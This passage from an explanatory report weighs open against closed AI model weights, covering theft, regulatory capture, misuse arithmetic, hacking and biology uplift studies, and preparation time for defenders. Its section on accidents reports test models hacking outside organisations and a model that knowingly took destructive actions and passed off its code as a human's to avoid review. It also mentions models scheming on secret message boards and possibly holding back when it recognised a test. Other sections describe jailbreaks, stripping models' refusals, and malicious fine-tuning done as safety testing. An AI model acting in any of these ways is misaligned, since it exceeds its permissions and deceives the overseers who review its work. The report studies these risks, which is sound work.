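Howard expects that the more valuable a secret model becomes, the harder people will try to get its weights through burglary, blackmail, bribery or a job at the company. Davidson and colleagues regard insiders, especially senior executives, as the biggest threat. An executive may already have permission to use a model without safeguards, or may demand it. The researchers suggest dividing the stages of training between teams, having several people review all the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places so that anyone can check for tampering.

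The best evidence on the risk of theft comes from Anthropic, which sells itself on security and so had little reason to exaggerate the danger. In June it wrote that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the biological abilities of its Mythos 5 model without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority, or that the risk was greater than for other models on the market.

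If a closed model is stolen, the thief has the full model while law-abiding people have a filtered version or nothing. That would be a bad outcome, but publishing the weights would give the model to that thief and every other attacker. A spy agency that steals a model, by contrast, has good reason not to share it. Theft therefore counts against closed models only to the extent that wide access would have helped potential victims more than it helped those other attackers.

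A faulty safeguard can cause harm even if nothing is stolen. Howard cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that if only a handful of companies can build the best models, the resulting monoculture may worsen security risks. If a hospital, a bank and a water company all use assistants built on one model, an attack that works on one might work on all three. But the model's developer can also repair all three at once, as Anthropic did for all Fable users with its new filter in July.

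Buying from several suppliers also reduces this risk, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces do so. Three or four developers may be enough, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Who writes the safety rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's view that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few of them have most of the money.

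Big American developers have a commercial motive to warn of AI's dangers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that their warnings come just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word, because the large companies created the rules and so controlled them from the start. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that this spending rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, as the prospect of regulation grew.

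Lobbying totals don't show what a company asked for, though, and the companies have not always asked for more rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes them citing the rivalry with China to argue for lighter regulation. They also don't always agree. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic had backed a few weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. A company trying only to protect itself from scrutiny would be unlikely to want these requirements, although a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one.

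Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the charge of capture that month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he agreed open models can increase competition and give customers more control. In its published position, Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models as a category. It wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

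These proposals can be judged partly by whom they would burden. Chip controls mainly burden Chinese developers, and a crackdown on distillation burdens companies that are behind, so both would protect Anthropic's lead. Testing would bind Anthropic too, but perhaps less than it would bind open-weight developers. A closed developer can pass a test with its filters switched on, while a tester has to assume that users of an open-weight model will remove its safeguards. Howard wrote in 2023 that an open model could never offer the same guarantees as an approved closed one, even if both came from exactly the same training. A rule with neutral wording might therefore exclude open models above a certain level of ability.

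That could still be the right rule, because the difference in risk is real. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but notes that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced tools. A company's financial interest is a reason to have someone else check its warnings, though it doesn't show that they are false.

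Rules that removed open models could make this checking harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, since researchers can modify and study open weights more freely than closed models. Supporters of open models have interests too. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter asking policymakers to keep the frontier "plural" and avoid premature restrictions on open models. Microsoft rents out computing power to people who run models, so it can profit from many developers' success.

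### Accidents at the gatekeepers

In 2026, during tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of outside organisations that had not agreed to take part. To find out how dangerous a model is at hacking, a developer has to let it try, often without the safeguards applied to customers. If the barriers around the test fail, the attack reaches real computers. Account checks and bans don't prevent this, because the developer is the user.

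The danger extends beyond hacking tests. According to Anthropic's June system card, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. The company's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that these actions were transgressive. During internal work, it once tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

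These incidents undermine the assumption that a dangerous model is harmless as long as outsiders can't use it, but they are much weaker evidence for giving the models to more people. Fortune reported Zuckerberg's case for wide distribution alongside the news that a Meta model had hacked a company, so a preference for openness evidently does not prevent such accidents. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for turning AI safety into a question of who holds power even though OpenAI's models had been scheming against OpenAI on secret message boards. If nobody can reliably control a system, distributing it equally only increases the number of people who have it and can't control it.

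Concentrated control worsens a conflict of interest. The company that caused an accident often also investigates it, decides how much to publish and announces when it is safe to resume. The accidents also give less reason to expect that a few suppliers will fail independently, since several made similar mistakes in the same year.

### One developer or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest comparison of having fewer developers with having more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at nearly all intellectual work. The paper compares a single project that does all the pretraining in the West with several competing projects. It doesn't compare closed models with downloadable ones, so it addresses how many developers should control access to AI but not whether any should.

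A single project would face less competitive pressure from other Western developers to neglect safety, but China might speed up in response. The project would have far more power than any one of several projects would. No rival would have both the skill and the incentive to expose its misconduct, and without competitors it would have little reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would work more closely with the US government, so the two might become a single centre of power.

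Concentrating development in a single project could make security better or worse. A single project has fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them with. But it is a more valuable target, and it may have so many staff and buildings that it offers more ways in than several small projects would. Forethought expects that most thieves would find it harder to steal from. China might not, because it is among the most capable thieves and would try harder.

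Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. It admits that several judgements behind this guess could be wrong. Regulation might fail to restrain competing Western companies, the government might be unable to secure several projects at once, or China might lack the chips to speed up. Someone might also design a single project with effective checks. The balance would also change if AI systems were very likely to escape human control and a single project made that much less likely. The writers put the risk of catastrophe from such systems below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and had not modelled the trade-off in detail.

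The main counter-argument in the comments is that each new project is like a draw from an urn containing safe and unsafe AI systems. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophically unsafe system, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 23% with five. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here a catastrophe could happen even if developers agreed completely about what is wise. The commenter applied similar reasoning to theft. If a thief has a 50% chance of robbing one central project, but only a 33% chance with each of three because the thief's effort is divided, the chance of at least one success rises to 70%.

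This argument depends on one unsafe system doing more harm than several safe ones can prevent. The commenter thinks it would, because people are easy to kill or threaten and hard to protect. Someone replied that more projects also mean more attempts to make AI safe, and that one success might rescue everyone. If two projects in five succeed, the world may be better off than with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of success, since the safe systems could help contain the others. The commenter doubted that companies would share such a discovery with competitors. The replier conceded that a single project could become the safer option once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. So the case for several projects is stronger for the models of the next few years than for later ones.

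### Few developers without unaccountable power

The commenter also argued that letting regulators decide who may train which models, and how, is effectively centralisation. Forethought's side replied that it isn't, because the regulator would not possess the technology. This distinction matters for all four objections. Three developers who need outside approval for a dangerous release are in a very different position from three who answer only to their founders. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

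Regulation can give someone outside a company the power to say no. Howard worries that a licensing board for the world's most powerful technology might itself become the most powerful group in the world. He would instead regulate uses, by making people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and by securing things like DNA printers. Such rules are useful, but they do little about users who hide or live abroad. Davidson and colleagues would divide oversight. Legislators from every major party would see what the strongest models can do, and courts and committees could check the officials in charge. The June 2026 order fell well short of this.

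Divided oversight still leaves officials dependent on what the companies tell them. Outside evaluators can reduce this dependence if they have enough access. METR and AISI both tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Evaluators may also have to take a company's word for its fixes, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI's monitoring. The stronger Massachusetts bill would have helped by requiring tests and letting a public official sue. Meta is trying private oversight. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them. A company that grants such a power voluntarily may be able to take it back.

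Evaluators also need to know that a model exists. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that no rule required American developers to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally, which are the models a plotter would want. To find a hidden loyalty in a model, auditors might need its training data and access to its internals as well as ordinary tests. They would also need skills close to the developer's own, which are easier to find when several developers are near the frontier. Having only one developer there would therefore weaken outside evaluation as well as competition.

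Public ownership would remove shareholders' interest in favourable rules, but it would give control of the strongest AI to the government, which already commands the army and the police. Davidson and colleagues therefore prefer partnerships between government and companies to nationalisation. Forethought suggests a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares models slightly behind its best with competing companies, which would adapt them and sell access. It warns that a government can abandon this arrangement at any time, because it is "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Rival developers, by contrast, can restrain a powerful company even when nobody in charge wants them to.

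Konwinski proposes a publicly and philanthropically supported research commons to give university scientists frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest companies. It could still test a company's claims about danger, and train people who could work for a regulator without having first worked for the companies it regulates.

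## How wider access adds to the risk of misuse

Rival developers and independent researchers can check a powerful AI company only if they have capable models of their own. But as such models spread, it becomes more likely that someone who wants to hurt people will have one. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause harm on a very large scale.
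2. Most of them fail, or never try, because they lack the skill.
3. Capable AI models can supply that skill.
4. After a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor all the use people make of them or take them back.

If all four hold, every sufficiently capable model that a developer publishes makes a catastrophe more likely, and the developer can't undo the increase.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people want to cause mass harm and that a lack of skill can hinder them. In the early 1990s it tried and failed to make effective biological weapons. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The cult had plenty of money and several trained scientists, so a lone amateur would presumably have found the work harder still. Terrorists have not yet carried out a major attack with AI's help, but developers and government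 testing institutes now treat one as credible, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026).

### Why a release is irreversible

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that, by default, the developer of an open-weight model sees none of its use. Hosting companies could agree to watch for abuse, but an attacker can avoid them.

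A developer also cannot easily limit who gets a model's weights. In March 2023 Meta tried to restrict access to its first LLaMA model, but the weights soon became available to practically anyone.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

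An attacker who doesn't know how to remove a model's refusals may find a version with them already removed. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### The arithmetic of access

A simple formula shows why the number of people with access matters. Suppose each of *N* people has the same yearly chance *p* of using a model to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each acts independently. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

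*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each person with access has an independent probability *p* of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse, with users in place of developers. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of an attack is 0.1% with a thousand people, 9.5% with a hundred thousand and 63% with a million. With ten million people, an attack is almost certain.

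The conclusion depends heavily on what fraction of people with access would carry out a catastrophic attack in a given year, which nobody knows. One in a million is an illustration and may well be too high, since it would imply about 8,000 attacks a year if all eight billion people had access. At one in a hundred million, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1% if a million people have access and 63% if a hundred million do.

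The formula also assumes that every user is equally likely to attack. Suppose instead that, among a million users, ten each have a 10% chance of attacking and the rest have none. The average chance per user is still one in a million, and the chance of at least one attack is about the same, at 65%. But a company that could identify and refuse those ten people would remove the whole risk without restricting anyone else. Vetting is therefore more valuable than simply limiting the number of users. This is also a serious problem for open weights, because nobody can refuse those ten people access.

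People do not act independently. If a million users each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be 63%. If they instead radicalised one another in groups of ten, and each group attacked together or not at all, they would make only 100,000 separate decisions. At a one-in-a-million chance per group, the yearly chance of an attack would fall to 9.5%. However, an attack by ten people might be worse, and one successful attack could inspire others.

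*p* also combines wanting to attack, knowing how and being able to do it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes would-be attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A model adds a lot of the knowledge and some of the technical skill. It does much less to help someone get a laboratory, find trustworthy accomplices or work for a year without arousing suspicion. If such obstacles stop 99 of every 100 people who would otherwise succeed, the chance of an attack among a million users falls from 63% to 1%.

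Keeping a model closed does not reduce *p* to zero, because users get past safeguards and thieves may steal the weights. If a closed model's safeguards stopped only half of the attacks, there would still be a 39% chance of at least one attack among a million users. Publishing the weights would then add 24 percentage points, a large increase but much less than the 63 points it would add if the safeguards stopped every attack.

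The risk of misuse from open weights accumulates over time. A yearly chance of 0.1% becomes about 1% over ten years. If the developer of a closed model discovers the danger in the first year, it can withdraw the model and avoid most of that risk. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the risk continues until the world finds some other way to reduce it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

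Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

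Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but the physicists of the 1930s did not know that it would. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery. Banning glass would have been impractical. Almost every obstacle between wanting to attack and succeeding would disappear, and among billions of people, even a tiny fraction willing to attack would make disaster nearly certain.

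Publishing the weights of an AI model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials would be close to drawing a black ball. No model available today is known to be that dangerous. Bostrom left open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to test, because a civilisation that has drawn only white and grey balls learns little about what is still in the urn.

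Bostrom considers drastic remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, far more effective preventive policing and stronger global governance. In its extreme form, preventive policing would mean watching everyone nearly all the time. Anyone worried about the power of a few AI companies has much more reason to fear a government that could do this. Bostrom's hypothesis gives the strongest reason for keeping a truly catastrophic ability out of circulation, but it doesn't show that any particular model has such an ability.

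### Measuring marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that gives dangerous answers may add none if people could easily get the same answers elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then establishes how much of this harm already happens and which defences exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add and asks how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

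A model can write convincing phishing emails, but criminals already send huge numbers of them, and spam filters work on emails written by people and by machines. A study that only shows a model writing a good phishing email therefore establishes very little about added risk. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left out at least part of the analysis needed to establish added risk. They noted that an incomplete study can still be right.

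Their own provisional judgements in 2024 differed by threat. They thought open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They thought open models added considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. They acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

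A model's estimated marginal risk also depends on what the analyst compares it with. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the marginal risk of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. This rating means, among other things, that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

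That comparison makes sense for one company deciding whether to publish, because withholding Beam would not remove the other models, but it works badly as a rule for everyone. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that makes an attack 7% more likely than the previous best open model did. Each can truthfully say it added little, but together they nearly double the risk. A government deciding whether to restrict open models as a group should instead compare them with closed models and their actual, imperfect safeguards.

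### Synthetic sexual abuse images

The evidence that open models add to harm is strongest for sexual abuse images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They draw on earlier research, including a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet.

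Kapoor and colleagues noted that people faked sexual images with photo-editing software long before modern AI, but that it took some skill. Open models can produce images of specific people, and once somebody shares a model adapted for this purpose, others can use it with very little skill. The developer of a closed image service, by contrast, can enforce rules against such requests. Many open image models run on a phone or a laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping their spread was generally not feasible. They favoured acting against the distribution of models adapted for abuse and of the images themselves.

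In this case all the premises of the misuse argument hold on a smaller scale. Enough people want the images, a lack of skill used to stop many of them, the models supply that skill, and nobody can recall the models. The expected number of offences, *N* × *p*, is a better measure here than the chance of at least one, because a single catastrophe isn't the main concern. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of people with access doubles the expected number of offences.

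Open models are the most common tool, but that doesn't show how many more images exist because of them, since some offenders would have used other software. Still, the harm is already happening, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that the volume of synthetic material could overwhelm the police who investigate it.

### Hacking

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards and trains it for harm. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss, using a method called malicious fine-tuning. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model by trial and error to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related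 to creating a threat and let it browse the web.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI classed as "High" risk in either field. It might have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

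OpenAI's test was much better than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests, because it looked at what a capable attacker might do. But it was only OpenAI's best attempt with the methods and time it had in 2025. Attackers can keep the weights permanently and try again with later methods. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release.

Later tests show that refusals may do little to stop a skilled user. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gave the open-weight model 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten practical tasks that required developing a working attack on a known software flaw, and it refused none of them.

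The practical tasks resembled legitimate security work because they included no stated criminal purpose, and a competent attacker wouldn't state one either. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested. CAISI calls these findings a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because it tried only prompting and did not remove the model's refusals.

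How much such a model helps an attacker depends on its skill, and the test results are mixed. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

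Zero successes out of 41 is reassuring, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Kimi K3 also got further than GLM-5.2 on the simulated company network that AISI had used to test earlier models. It reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

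UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the network, so a failed attempt had no consequences for the attacker. Ten test attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but if the true rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one complete success.

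Attackers already use AI against real targets. On 13 August 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that hackers abroad had attacked government agencies in July using both manual work and AI agents (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). A day earlier, the Israeli security company Dream had described a four-day campaign by a team of AI agents against an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream found that the intruders had compromised 85 government accounts, taken more than 2,500 personnel records and moved into connected organisations, including at least seven energy companies (Lagonsin, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*).

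This incident is good evidence that AI agents can help carry out a serious intrusion, but weak evidence about open weights. The ministry named OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, as an example of the tools involved. Such programs can run on closed models as well as open ones, and the ministry did not say which model the attackers used. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't check the details. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, told Reuters that a capable person must still have chosen the target and set the goal. The case therefore doesn't show that a model can make up for an attacker's lack of skill.

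Reports about which models hackers choose are more directly relevant to openness. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* summarises a Bloomberg report from August 2026 that Chinese state-sponsored groups using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers found that these groups mostly used DeepSeek's models, which were less capable than competitors' models but were cheaper and refused fewer requests. Some groups had also managed to use Claude Code and ChatGPT, so closing every open model would not have stopped them all.

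State hackers already had the skill, and cheap AI let them attack more often. The misuse argument is mostly about people who could not otherwise have attacked, but cheap models can add a lot of harm without creating any new attackers. The same newsletter describes an analysis of American water systems by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank. Each plant serves a small area, so breaking into plants one by one used to take too much work for too little disruption. If AI automates much of that work, thousands of minor targets become worth attacking.

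AI also seems to be helping less experienced attackers. Anthropic's study of banned accounts found that the least skilled attackers used almost as many techniques as the most skilled. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that lone individuals can now mount attacks that would not have been possible even a year earlier. Both findings concern users of Claude, a closed model, so they support the premise that models supply skill but don't show how much open weights add to the risk. It is well established that AI helps hackers and that some of them prefer cheap, permissive open models, but it is much less certain how much damage open models have added.

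### Biology

Biological weapons are the usual example of a catastrophe that one person might cause with enough help. Open models already have much of the relevant textbook knowledge. Reflection AI tested Beam and twelve other open-weight models on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens of biosecurity concern. The models got between 48% and 61% right. SecureBio, which reported the results for human experts, says that a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own area.

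Closed models no longer have much of an advantage on questions about biological risk. Zhang notes that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in this area. The leading Chinese open models of the time did about as well.

An AI model that answers questions well may not be much help to a beginner, so researchers have run trials with people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some. People who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests that included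 a comparison with experts, novices using AI did better than experts working without it. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

All the main models in that study were closed, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses despite the safeguards. This suggests that the closed models of 2025 were poor at restricting access to biological knowledge, and that an open model of similar ability would have added little to the risk. That may have changed since then, because Anthropic's newer biological filters blocked a great deal in 2026, though they also let through work that could have helped someone with bad intentions.

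Putting this knowledge to use still takes skilled work with cells and liquids. The largest public test of whether AI helps novices do that work was a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

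Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but chance could explain that difference. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

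The headline result is weaker than it looks because so few people finished. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. They calculate that, with the actual numbers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners a huge benefit, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

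The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study the work outside their sessions. They were also beginners, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people with some training are better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful questions. A trained biologist with bad intentions may gain much more from AI than these volunteers did, and the trial doesn't measure that.

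*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that models give large gains in access to information, substantial gains in design work, and low and uncertain gains across the full chain of steps needed to cause harm. Nobody can ethically test that full chain with real weapons, so estimates of catastrophic risk rely on results from separate steps and judgement about how they fit together. Biology is the field with the largest possible harm, and this limit on testing leaves it with the weakest direct evidence. The available results don't show that current open models would let an ordinary person cause a pandemic, but they don't rule out some added risk.

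### Why reassuring results date quickly

Trials with human volunteers come closest to measuring real added risk, but they are slow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that evidence from such trials applies to particular models and soon becomes obsolete. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after their trial ended. Participants had mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers had released several stronger ones by the time the results were published.

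Results from hacking tests can become outdated even faster. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test that requires a long attack across several systems. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks early in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* then reported the first success on this test by any open-weight model the company had tested.

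The reassuring part of the Kimi K3 assessment was out of date within weeks. On ExploitBench, the test with 41 browser flaws, UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on 23 July. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities, and reported a score of 54.4%. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. The scores aren't strictly comparable because Z.ai ran its own test. Even so, an open-weight model had apparently come close to one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

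Newer models don't always help people more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* records a dip in biological uplift with Claude Opus 4.6. The dip may be real, or the model may have recognised the trial as a test and held back. Some obstacles, such as a beginner's clumsiness with a pipette, may persist however good the advice becomes. Evaluators therefore can't simply extrapolate from an older model's results and have to test the new model.

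Alarming test results stay valid for longer than reassuring ones. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If a test finds that an open model can help someone carry out a serious attack, the model will keep that ability for as long as copies exist, and only better defences can make it less useful to attackers. If the test finds no such ability, the result applies only to that model, used with the tools and methods available that month. The developer has to decide on that basis whether to publish a model it can never withdraw.

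## Whether defenders can prepare before a capability spreads

Defences against a downloadable model's dangerous abilities take time to build. A developer that holds a model back for a few months gives software makers, hospitals, power companies and health agencies time to prepare, even if it can't prevent the ability from spreading. The value of the delay depends on what they can do in that time.

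The preparation window is the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. It can be shorter or longer than the capability lag. If a developer keeps a discovery to itself for two months, defenders lose two months of preparation. A good forecast can let them start preparing before anyone has built the model.

### Delay instead of prevention

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should not try to prevent the spread of dangerous abilities indefinitely. She accepts that terrorists may use AI for attacks that kill thousands or millions of people, but objects to nonproliferation on practical grounds. Governments can track how fast AI is advancing by watching the few largest and most expensive systems. To stop novices from hacking a power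 grid, however, they would have to restrict a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach.

She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls never had to go that far. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that these controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, but still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

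Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which she supports, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough, since someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or power companies might prove very hard to reform. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

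*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes more systematically what preparation could involve. It sets out a chain of events in which someone develops an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, this causes some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Withholding a model or training it to refuse requests acts on the start of the chain. Adaptation takes the spread of the ability as given and acts on the later steps, much as a country can build flood defences whether or not the world cuts its emissions.

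Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways to reduce harm from a threat such as an attack on a power grid: avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes an attempt harder or riskier, for example because the government has become better at detecting and prosecuting intruders. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example because engineers have already repaired the flaw the attacker hoped to use. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, through backup generators in hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid. Backup generators are useful even if nobody predicted which flaw the attacker would use, so they suit a period in which new abilities arrive faster than anyone can study them.

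Somebody still has to identify each risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also suggested in 2024 that defenders could use frontier systems to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools, and Anthropic tried almost exactly this in 2026.

### How long the window lasted

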